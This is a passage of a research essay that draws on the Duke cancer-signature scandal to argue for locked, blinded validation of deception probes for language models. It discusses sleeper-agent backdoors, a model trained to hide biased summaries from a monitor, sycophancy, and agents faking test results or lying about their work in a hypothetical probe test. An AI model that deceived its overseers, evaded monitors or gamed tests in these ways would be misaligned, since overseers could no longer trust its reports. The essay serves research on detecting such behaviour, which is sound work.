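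To look for repeated samples, Baggerly and Coombes calculated the correlation between every pair of columns and flagged pairs above 0.9999. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. Sixty appeared once, 14 twice, six three times, and four appeared four times. Some of the repeated samples had contradictory labels. One was labelled sensitive once and resistant three times, so no classifier could get all four entries right.

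Even with consistent labels, repetition makes a test look more precise than it is. If each sample appears *m* times, the number of independent samples that would give the same precision is

(sum of *m*)² / (sum of *m*²) = 122² / (60×1 + 14×4 + 6×9 + 4×16) ≈ 64

This is lower than 84 because the repeated samples count for more than the others.

In a 2008 correction, the Duke team explained that the same samples had appeared in several public datasets. It replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, but only 80 were distinct, and six of those were labelled both sensitive and resistant. Baggerly and Coombes compared the list with the study that had collected the samples. By that study's rules, 48 of the 80 were sensitive, but the Duke team had labelled 29 of those 48 as resistant.

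As with doxorubicin, the sensitive and resistant groups were swapped at least once for every drug that Baggerly and Coombes could check in more than one source. When they avoided these errors and applied the method to patients, its predictions were no better than chance.

### Why the signatures were convincing

The cisplatin signature seemed to make biological sense. Cisplatin damages a cancer cell's DNA, and cells that repair DNA well can resist it. The Duke team highlighted the repair genes ERCC1 and ERCC4 on the signature's gene list when it published the signature in 2007.

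Baggerly and Coombes ran the team's own software to see where the list had come from. The published genes were one row out of place in the data table. After correcting for this, the software produced 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were the ones that the paper had singled out as meaningful: two measurements of ERCC1, one of ERCC4 and one of another gene linked to DNA repair. Two of the four weren't on the type of chip that had supplied the data. Baggerly and Coombes could not say how these four entries had got onto the list, but they had not come from the analysis, so they were no evidence that it had found real biology.

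A 2007 paper in Lancet Oncology offered other apparent support. It applied the signatures to patients in a European breast cancer trial and suggested that using the predictions could have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%. But a laboratory had measured all of one treatment group's samples on different dates and a different scanner from the other group's. The Duke team had also used three different formulas to predict responses to three drug combinations. One formula added four probabilities and subtracted their product, so four probabilities of 0.5 would give a "probability" of 1.94. The team then rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1.

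The best result in the European study was an AUROC of 0.943 for cyclophosphamide, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 in their closest reconstruction. Cyclophosphamide also has no direct effect on cells in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. The cell lines therefore could not be sorted into sensitive and resistant groups, and any signature supposedly built from those groups must have come from something else.

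Nevins called this study a blinded validation, meaning that the people making the predictions did not know the outcomes. Goldberg (2010) reported in *By Defending Potti, Duke Officials Become Target Of Charges Of Institutional Failure* that Mauro Delorenzi, one of the study's European authors, said the data had not been blinded. Each new paper made the earlier ones look more credible, although the same team at Duke had made the predictions each time.

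### How the trials ended

After Baggerly and Coombes published their analysis in September 2009, the NCI contacted Duke, which suspended the trials and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly found that the labels were wrong for all the validation samples in some newly posted data, and he sent Duke a report. Nevins asked officials not to show it to the reviewers, and the officials agreed, saying it might bias the review. The reviewers judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", although they couldn't find a description of the methods detailed enough to reproduce the papers' results. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

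The NCI's statisticians then tried to reproduce the cisplatin results and failed. In July, The Cancer Letter revealed that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, which led Duke to stop enrolling patients again within days. Before that, nearly three years of published statistical criticism had led only to a temporary pause. On 19 July, after enrolment had stopped, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts, later joined by two more, urged the NCI's director to have the trials suspended until a fully independent review was complete.

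In October, Duke told the NCI that several datasets used to validate the cisplatin signature were flawed. It ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011, and journals began retracting the papers. By 2015 there had been more than ten retractions and several legal settlements, according to Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015).

It is hard to tell how much harm the signatures did. The trials used them to choose among standard treatments, so a signature with no predictive power would have assigned patients more or less arbitrarily. If the method had worked but the labels had been reversed, it would have steered patients away from the drug more likely to help them. The Cancer Letter obtained an email in which Nevins acknowledged to co-authors that the cisplatin signature did not distinguish responders from non-responders once the labels were correct.

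### Careless errors and altered data

Baggerly and Coombes called the problems simple errors and did not accuse anyone of fraud in their paper. People can easily shift a spreadsheet column by one row or forget whether 1 means sensitive or resistant. Combining overlapping public datasets could have produced the duplicate leukaemia samples.

The official finding of misconduct, in November 2015, concerned other acts. The Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) concluded that Potti had altered datasets to make predictors look more accurate. He had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and switched the recurrence status of 46 of 89 samples in another. He had also changed drug-sensitivity values in the cisplatin data given to the NCI. In a grant application, he had claimed that six of 33 patients responded to a drug when only four had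 enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The 24 patients whose response labels were altered show how deliberate changes can differ from careless ones. The original data had 34 responders and 99 non-responders. Twelve patients moved in each direction, which left the totals unchanged, so the kind of count used to find the problem in the leukaemia data would not have detected the changes.

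Random errors on this scale would have made the signature look worse. Let *a* be the share of examples labelled positive that are really negative, and *b* the share labelled negative that are really positive. If the errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores, a true AUROC of *A* is measured as

0.5 + (*A* − 0.5)(1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 12/34 and *b* = 12/99, random errors would have removed almost half of any advantage over chance. But the Institute of Medicine reports that the signature appeared to work with the altered labels and not with the correct ones.

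Careless errors can also favour the researcher, because people usually look harder for mistakes when a result is disappointing. They will probably find a reversed label that makes a classifier fail, but may never check for one that makes it succeed. This can happen with probes too, since many datasets code honest and deceptive as 0 and 1. A quick check is to run the probe on a few blatant lies, much as Baggerly and Coombes looked at a cell line known to resist the drug.

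### What would show that a model was deceiving

In the Duke case, investigators could compare the labels with the original records. A deception dataset may have no such records, because the label depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

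Much misleading behaviour doesn't meet this definition. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player's bluff is more complex because it depends on what the player expects an opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues place a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice closer to the dog than to the poker player.

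Researchers have to change the circumstances to tell a reflex from a strategy. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. With a model, researchers can vary what its audience knows and see whether its answers change to match. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment that shows why this is necessary. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to hide its bias or had acquired a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities.

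Role-play makes labelling even harder. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK asks the model to play a secret service agent who has to tell the US president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that it was, but added descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. This would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, although a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be lying.

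Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but one rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Asked to guess who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. These questions may have made the models more suspicious, so their replies don't prove that the model treated the scene as fiction while answering the MASK prompt.

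A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to this identity under most questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a researcher who labelled the statement a lie because Gemini normally gives its own name would train a probe on a wrong label.

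In all these cases, we have to infer two unknowns from one observation. If we know what an animal wants, we can often work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In a conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so there may be no other behaviour to compare them with. An agent that edits files or makes trades leaves better evidence, since its actions can contradict its account of them. But Smith and colleagues warn that realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations.

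One response is to drop intent from the definition and detect any statement the model believes is false. Such examples are easier to collect, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believed at the time.

Another approach is to rely on models that write out a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for current models. But if every deceptive example contains such a plan, a probe can succeed by detecting words about deception, and nobody will know whether it works on a model that deceives without using such words.

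### Labels that changed on review

Hopkins and colleagues' dataset of model lies shows how much these difficulties matter in practice. As in MASK, they looked for contradictions between a model's neutral answers and its answers under pressure. They first labelled lies using automatic signs, such as a changed answer. When they then gave GPT-5 the full background to each case and had it judge whether the model had lied, about 25% of the labels changed.

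Many of the labelling problems came from sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. A hint from the user sometimes made a model change its answer at random, towards the user's opinion or away from it. The automatic rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as a lie, even when it was random. For self-sycophancy, in which a model defends its own earlier statements against the evidence, 46% of the labels were unstable.

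Changing a label does not necessarily correct it. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with those of one human annotator, using ten or fewer examples of each type. Agreement ranged from 60% for lies in games to 100% for sycophancy, and the comparison did not include self-sycophancy. The researchers wrote that they found it "difficult to trust even our best labels".

If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.75. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on. If that figure comes from examples not used in training, the random error rates in the two classes can total at most 10%. So either GPT-5's review removed most of the mistakes, or the remaining ones follow a pattern that a detector can learn. Hopkins and colleagues suspect such a pattern for sycophancy, where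 a detector may have learned only to recognize agreement.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because they can raise the score. An ordinary held-out test won't detect them, since the same rule produces the labels in both the training and test data.

Some labels may describe a fact the model has no access to. Hopkins and colleagues showed a model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then a question with the star beside a wrong answer. The model often chose the starred answer and gave a plausible reason that left out the star. They labelled this a lie about its reasoning, but they point out that the process that produced the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, a probe could fail to find deception because there was none.

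### Models trained to deceive as stand-ins

The Duke team used cell lines in place of patients because a laboratory can give cells any drug and measure the result. Similarly, safety researchers use models trained to deceive because they know what they trained those models to do. Either stand-in may lack something that matters in the real case. The cells in the dish, for example, lacked the chemistry that activates cyclophosphamide.

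In an early example from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. In follow-up work, they used probes to detect when the models were about to misbehave. According to Smith and colleagues, that follow-up suggests the models may have been carrying out a conditioned reflex. A probe could succeed by detecting that the trigger had been activated. A model that learned to deceive people through ordinary training might have no trigger, so the sleeper-agent results are weak evidence about whether a probe would catch it.

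Researchers have since tried to build models with hidden beliefs instead of simple triggers. One method is to fine-tune a model on invented documents about a world in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model holds the belief, with much the same methods and uncertainty as for any other model.

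A model that admits its lie as soon as someone asks is an easy case, and probably not a very strategic deceiver. But if researchers train the model never to admit the lie, they lose the simplest way to check that it holds the underlying belief at all. They can partly solve this by choosing a belief that also affects other behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is female may give different advice without ever stating the belief. Even then, the model might be acting out a role rather than holding the belief.

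On these newer models, Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors performed near chance, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes performed well on most of the models they were tested on. Both tests provide better evidence than the sleeper agents did, because the models concealed something about themselves, although people had still trained them to conceal it.

Stand-ins also need suitable controls. If every deceptive model has been fine-tuned and every honest one has not, a detector may be responding to the fine-tuning. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post on deception probes, argues that researchers need a range of scores from harmless models before they can call a high score suspicious. It adds that such models are hard to match because different training methods can change the length, style or language of a model's output. Researchers could fine-tune the controls in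 the same way on a harmless habit, then check whether a probe developed on models made by one method works on models made by another.

Cancer researchers can eventually test a signature built on cell lines by giving patients the drug and seeing whether their tumours shrink. AI researchers may have no equivalent way to check their stand-ins for naturally arising deception, and in late 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in ordinary use at all.

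They suggest that it may be more practical to detect specific misbehaviour that current models show, such as altering a software test so that faulty code passes. Researchers can label this from the record of what the model did, without first deciding what it believed. A detector that worked on such cases would be useful but still untested on strategic deception.

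## Locked procedures, independent testing and open records

American rules allowed the Duke signatures to reach patients without prior review by an outside regulator. A laboratory can put a test it developed into use on its own authority, which is not possible for a drug. The Institute of Medicine committee did not propose abolishing that route, but it set out the steps researchers should follow, in order, before a test affects anyone's treatment. Much of that sequence would suit a probe.

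### The sequence recommended in 2012

The committee divided the work into five steps:

1. Build a candidate test and define it completely, including what it measures, how it computes a result and what doctors will use it for.
2. Lock the computation by writing down every step and then leaving it alone.
3. Confirm the locked test on independent samples, if possible without knowing the patients' outcomes until the results are in.
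4. Have a certified clinical laboratory turn it into a working test. The laboratory checks that it measures the molecules accurately and that the result is related to the patient's condition, then locks the whole test.
5. Use the test in a clinical trial to find out whether patients benefit.

A "bright line" separates the last two steps. Once a test has crossed it, any change requires a return to validation and approval from an ethics board. A substantial change may require restarting the trial.

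The committee wanted stricter checks for these tests than for ordinary ones because knowledge of biology is so little help in catching their mistakes. A doctor who measures the single protein HER2 in a breast tumour knows what the protein does there. Nobody can tell whether a formula with dozens of genes or a probe with 8,192 weights makes sense by looking at it, so the evidence for either has to be statistical.

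No experiment has compared tests developed in this order with tests developed differently. The committee based its advice on published work and on case studies of tests that had succeeded or failed. The Institute of Medicine noted that researchers had published many candidate tests but few had reached clinical use. The evidence for each step therefore comes mostly from what happened when researchers left it out.

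### Locking

A locked procedure prevents researchers from adjusting a test after seeing its results. It also makes clear which version of the test a later result applies to, which was unclear when one group tested an altered version of the 70-gene breast cancer signature. The developers of Oncotype DX, by contrast, fixed their genes, formula and cut-offs before testing the score on stored tissue, so the result applied to the test that doctors later bought.

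Yousef (2019) observes in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers* that developers often describe a classifier as "frozen" but go on collecting data and updating the algorithm. Its accuracy can then fall well outside the published confidence interval, because that interval accounts only for variation in the choice of test patients. Yousef therefore wants researchers to estimate how much the result would vary if they drew a new training set as well as new test patients.

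When developers revise a classifier and test it again on the same samples, the second test is not independent, because the first results influenced the revision. Yousef calls for rules that penalize this practice. Probe researchers can easily do the same, since retraining a linear probe takes seconds and many of them use the same few public deception datasets.

Locking works almost the same way for probes. The researcher saves the weights, threshold and code in a file and publishes its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if a single character of the file is altered. Anyone can later confirm that the file used in the test is the one that existed before it. Yousef also asks researchers to record how they arrived at their features and classifier, as they would in a laboratory notebook. For a probe, software can do this automatically by logging every combination of layer, token position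 and penalty the researchers try.

### Blinded tests on independent samples

In Dupuy and Simon's audit, cancer researchers who held out a test set avoided the selection bias that affected nearly all those who relied on cross-validation. Blinding also protects against people changing labels or dropping awkward samples, knowingly or not. Potti could not have reversed patients' recorded responses if someone else had held the records until the predictions were submitted.

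Locking the procedure and testing on new samples don't protect against a confounder that is also present in the test samples. The 2002 blood test for ovarian cancer passed a blinded test even though the laboratory procedure had apparently changed partway through. Test samples need to be new and also come from a different source.

A single split of the data can also give a misleading result by chance. Yousef recounts that Dave and colleagues trained a model on biopsies from 95 patients with follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, to predict survival. They tested it on 96 other patients and found an association with survival, with a p-value below 0.001. Tibshirani then swapped the two groups, applied the same procedure to the 96 and could not recover the model. Gene lists often change when the training patients change, but after further analyses Tibshirani concluded that the original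 result had arisen by chance.

Probe researchers can do the swap in an afternoon. They can also write test settings that differ from the training settings in ways they choose, while a cancer researcher has to find another hospital with stored tissue and wait to see whether patients relapse. Blinding takes more thought, because the people who write the test settings must keep them from the people who build the probe, and whoever labels the responses must finish before seeing any scores.

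### MAQC-II

The largest trial of these practices in genomics was the second phase of the MicroArray Quality Control project, or MAQC-II, led by the US Food and Drug Administration. Shi, Campbell and colleagues published the results in Nature Biotechnology in 2010. Thirty-six teams tried to predict 13 endpoints from the same six datasets, such as liver damage in rats, response to chemotherapy in breast cancer and survival in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Together they built more than 30,000 models. They had to commit to their models before testing them on data they had not used for training.

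Unknown to the teams, four of the endpoints were controls. Two were the patients' sex, which can be predicted almost perfectly from gene expression, and two were random labels. A team that could not predict sex had probably made a mistake in its processing, and a team that reported success on the random labels had certainly made a mistake.

How well a model did depended mainly on the endpoint it had to predict. Nearly all teams found it easy to predict whether a breast tumour had the oestrogen receptor and hard to predict survival in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The team's skill also mattered. The choice of statistical method mattered much less, and simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones.

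MAQC-II did not compare careful practice with careless practice, so it can't show how many false findings the rules prevented. It does show that testing a locked model on untouched data gives a trustworthy estimate of performance. For some endpoints, that estimate showed that the data held little useful signal. MAQC-II also suggests caution about a single team's failure, since a deception probe may do badly because of the team that built it.

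An organizer could run a similar exercise for probes by giving several teams the same activations, with coded labels for deception, for something easy such as the language of the prompt, and for coin tosses. The organizer could also include activations from null models, which are easy to produce in this field. Besides a network with fully random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists networks with only one block of layers randomized, randomly rotated representations, and checkpoints saved partway through training. Geneticists have no tumour with randomly wired genes to use in this way, and the paper notes that few empirical sciences can build such comparisons.

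### Depositing data and code

The Institute of Medicine committee asked researchers to put their data in an independently managed database, with a description of how they produced it, and to keep the code available long term. It said publicly funded researchers should release the code to everyone, while a company could instead submit it to the regulator or describe the computation in a publication.

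Open data lets other people find mistakes, though it does not prevent them. Yousef quotes an editorial in Nature observing that the dispute over the ovarian cancer blood test would never have arisen if its developers had not posted their data online. The reanalysis of the cancer microbiome study also relied on publicly available data. At Duke, poorly labelled files and missing code made the same kind of check far slower.

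Requiring authors to deposit data does not guarantee that others can use it. In 2009 Ioannidis and colleagues tried to repeat one analysis from each of 18 microarray papers in Nature Genetics. They reproduced two, reproduced six in part or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce ten, most often because the data were missing. As a remedy, Yousef passes on advice from the statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani to publish the analysis script along with the raw data, and to use standard software that cross-validates the whole model search.

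Data from an open-weight model is easier to share than genomic data, because the transcripts contain no patients' genomes and anyone with the prompts, code and weights can regenerate the activations. Storing the activations is also practical. For each response, one averaged activation from each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B comes to about 655,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes each, so 10,000 responses need about 13 gigabytes. Researchers should keep all the layers, not only the one they chose for the probe.

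Probe researchers have one reason for secrecy that geneticists lack. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so a future model may be trained on a published test and may respond to it differently from a real situation. A reasonable compromise is to publish the training settings at once and withhold the test settings until the researchers have replaced them, provided that an outside group has a copy in the meantime.

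### Reporting checklists

Two checklists set out what researchers should report about a study. REMARK, which McShane, Altman and colleagues published in 2005, has 20 items for studies of tumour markers that predict a patient's outcome. The items include how the researchers selected patients, which variables they examined and how they chose any cut-off. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items for clinical prediction models of any kind, including those that use machine learning. It also covers access to the protocol, data and code.

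Checklists are meant to prevent omissions, such as the unclear descriptions of false-positive control that Dupuy and Simon found in their audit. But authors can tick an item without following it. Sekula and colleagues (2017) compared papers on tumour markers from before and after REMARK and found that reporting had become only slightly more complete.

Checklists are so cheap that probe researchers should adopt one anyway, but the medical versions would miss a good deal. A list for probes would need to ask about these points:

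- The exact model, chat template and numerical precision, and the layer and tokens the probe reads
- How many layers, prompts and probe types the researchers tried
- How many separate settings the examples came from, and the result for each
- What the researchers counted as deception, and who or what assigned the labels
- How a text-only classifier and a suitable null model performed

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that all interpretability studies declare the task, report the remaining error and the uncertainty, and test against null models. It also distinguishes estimation errors from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. Authors can report an AUROC correctly and still draw the unsupported conclusion that a model is honest, so a checklist should also require them to state the claim.

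### An instrument that changes with every model

The reforms described so far concern data and procedures, but the Institute of Medicine's sequence also assumes a stable measuring instrument. The committee described a test as an assay, which produces the measurements, and a computation that interprets them. A certified laboratory can validate both and then run them unchanged for years, and a gene such as ERCC1 is the same gene in every patient and hospital.

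A probe's assay is the model itself, and developers keep changing it. If a company trains a new model from scratch, coordinate 2,000 of its activations has no relation to coordinate 2,000 in the old model, so the old probe's weights are meaningless. Fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights, so the coordinates roughly keep their roles. An old probe may keep working, or it may fail without any outward sign. Such failures may partly explain why Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did badly on fine-tuned models.

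Applied literally, the bright-line rule would require a full validation after every model update, and companies update models far more often than laboratories replace an assay. But if operators ignored the rule, they would be relying on test results from an earlier version of the model. A more workable rule would match the amount of retesting to what the change could affect.

| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
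|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recall and false alarms, but not the ranking of responses | Choose it on development data, then recompute both rates from the stored test scores |
| New numerical precision or serving software | Activations, usually slightly | Rescore a stored reference set, and run the full test if scores move by more than a margin fixed in advance |
| New system prompt or chat template | Activations and behaviour | Blinded test on settings that use it |
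| Fine-tuning | Activations and behaviour | Rebuild the probe by the locked recipe, then run the full blinded test |
| Training the model on the probe's scores | Whether deceptive responses still look deceptive to the probe | Full blinded test, including kinds of deception absent from that training |
| New model | Everything | New probe and full blinded test |
| New use, such as coding agents instead of chat | The kinds of case the probe meets | Blinded test on settings from the new use |

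The stored reference set in the second row would be a poor shortcut for the other rows. It can show that a probe still gives the same scores to old examples, but after fine-tuning, the model might deceive in ways that those examples don't contain.

Researchers can keep the recipe fixed across models: the training prompts, the candidate layers, the rule for choosing among them and the rule for setting the threshold. This is close to Yousef's position that researchers should evaluate the method together with its variation from one training set to the next. If a recipe has a good record on earlier models, there is reason to expect it to work on the next one, but it still needs to be tested there, as the result for the sixth model in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* showed.

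Monitoring during training is even harder, because the weights change at every step. An operator could run the blinded test at planned intervals and publish how quickly the results drift, but would have to guess the probe's accuracy between tests.

### Who could act as the independent laboratory

Any competent university group can test a locked probe on an open-weight model without asking permission. Testing one on a proprietary model requires inside access, and two companies began to provide some in late 2026.

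Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to what the company's own risk assessors have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

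The effect of that power was visible within weeks in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It let METR tell readers this and describe which findings depended on the missing material. If the same thing happened to a probe's results, readers would have a verdict without the figures for each setting, and an outside verdict can be wrong, as the reviewers' verdict at Duke was.

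OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026, with four organizations. The table draws on announcements by two assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also draws on OpenAI's text as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Stated task | Some of the terms |
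|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
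| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks, unpaid; may use some of its own tools; may not publish results on internal-only models |

None of these stated tasks includes validating probes. Goodfire's work on model internals and METR's planned test of monitoring come closest, but Goodfire's main audience is the company itself, and a monitor may read text instead of activations.

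Some of the terms would help a blinded probe test, and others would hinder it. Transluce can bring its own evaluations, so a team in its position could keep test settings secret from the developer. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. But it could not publish a probe's results on a model that OpenAI uses only internally, where an unnoticed failure might matter most. The full report would still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

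Limits on talking to staff could also matter, because the engineers who built a probe know how many versions they discarded, and an assessor needs that history to judge selection bias. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

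The main difference between an AI assessor and a certified clinical laboratory is that the assessor has no set standards to follow. The laboratory works under a law that also applies to all its competitors, whereas each assessor negotiates its terms with the company it is assessing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the companies choose their reviewers and had sought considerable control over what the reviewers publish. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder for one team to run the same hidden test on both companies' models.

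Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more basic objection that auditors verify claims, and AI companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The objection is fair for a statement such as "our model is not deceptive". A claim about a locked probe can be much more definite, because it can specify the model, the settings, the share of cases caught and the false alarm rate. Such a claim would be a sensible place for an assessor to start.

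### A protocol for one deception probe

Suppose a team wants to show that a probe can catch an office agent lying about its own work. The agent runs on an open-weight model. It edits files and sends messages, and software logs each action. The figures below are invented for illustration.

**Writing the claim.** The builders define a positive example as a report that contradicts a log in the model's context. Having the log in context makes an innocent mistake less likely, though still possible, and the definition doesn't require guessing the model's motives. They claim that the probe will catch at least 70% of false reports on average and at least 50% in every setting. No setting should have a false positive rate above 3%.

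The builders create 20 settings, each with its own kind of task and its own reason for the model to lie. A second team creates 10 more and doesn't show them to anyone. Each setting supplies 100 false reports and 500 true ones, with the same ratio of false to true for every prompt.

**Making every choice inside the training settings.** The builders use 16 of their settings to compare 72 versions of the probe, which combine 12 layers, three penalty strengths and two ways of combining tokens. They cross-validate each version by leaving out one whole setting at a time, which means training 1,152 small probes. They pick the version with the best average and refit it on all 16 settings. They then choose the threshold that flags 1% of the 2,000 true reports in their last four settings, or 20 reports.

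The builders lock the procedure by saving the model's weights, the chat template, the numerical precision, the probe, the threshold and the analysis code, and publishing a hash of the whole package. The package also includes a text-only classifier built from the same 20 settings. Before locking the package, they use a few blatant lies to check that the labels are not reversed.

**Testing blind.** One member of the second team labels the new reports from the logs and publishes a hash of the labels. Another, who has not seen the labels, runs the locked probe on the reports in random order. The second team also searches for duplicates and adds two controls borrowed from MAQC-II: a batch of obvious lies and a batch of true reports with randomly assigned labels. No one combines the scores and labels until these steps are finished.

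**Reporting every setting.** The results might look like this:

| Test setting: what the agent lied about | False reports caught | True reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | 92% | 0.6% |
| Faking a test result | 90% | 1.0% |
| Making a payment | 88% | 0.4% |
| Skipping a required check | 85% | 0.8% |
| Inventing a source | 83% | 1.2% |
| Copying another agent's work | 81% | 0.8% |
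| Doing a hidden side task | 78% | 1.4% |
| Ignoring an instruction | 74% | 1.0% |
| Reading only part of a document | 35% | 0.6% |
| Deleting a file, reported in Finnish | 14% | 6.2% |

The probe failed the criteria its builders wrote down because it misses most lies about reading a document and is nearly useless in Finnish. A paper that gave only averages could still report that the probe had met its target, since its average recall is 72% at a false positive rate of 1.4%.

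The uncertainty also has to be calculated from the number of settings, because recall varies between them with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. With ten settings, the standard error of the average recall is 26/√10, or about 8 points. If the 1,000 false reports were independent, it would be 1.4 points. Yousef recommends using a first study of this kind as a pilot to plan a larger one, on the cautious assumption that the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. Here the samples are settings, so halving the standard error would take about 40 of them.

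The builders can't now remove the Finnish setting and say the probe was only meant for English, because the claim they locked did not include that limit. They can publish and test a narrower claim, or add other languages to the training data and build a better probe. In either case, the ten test settings have become development data, so the second team has to write new ones.

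## Rare events, alarm thresholds and prospective trials

In the hypothetical test of the office agent, one report in six was false. A real agent might lie far less often, and when lies are rarer, a larger share of a probe's alarms are false. A probe can therefore pass a careful blinded test and still be of little use. Cancer researchers also had to find out whether accurate tests were useful, and they put two gene signatures through trials with thousands of patients to do so.

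### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. A million responses would divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good responses | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 106. In general, if π is the share of responses that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

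*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

On a test set in which half the responses are bad, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be real. Tyagi and Heimersheim used such balanced test sets, as did McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Balanced sets are fine for measuring recall and the false positive rate, since neither depends on the proportion of bad responses. But an operator who wants to know what fraction of alarms will be real has to put a realistic value of π into the formula.

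Better recall would barely help. Even if the probe caught every bad response, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would need to run the probe on about 30,000 good responses and get no false alarms. Collecting that many is feasible because ordinary responses are plentiful.

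The burden of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If a person spends five minutes on every alarm, the alarms from a million responses would take about 840 hours to review. A second monitor could reduce that time by screening the flagged responses first. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad responses it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would pass on about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, but the two monitors together would miss 14 or 15 bad responses instead of five. These figures assume that the monitors make unrelated mistakes, but an innocent request that triggers one may well trigger the other.

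### Thirty catches and no misses

Good responses are easy to collect, but the number of bad ones limits how much a test can show about misses. Suppose a probe catches all 30 bad responses in its test set. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)³⁰. That chance is 5% when *m* is 9.5%, so a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. One miss among the 30 would raise the upper limit to about 15%.

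If there are no misses in *n* cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without a miss, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

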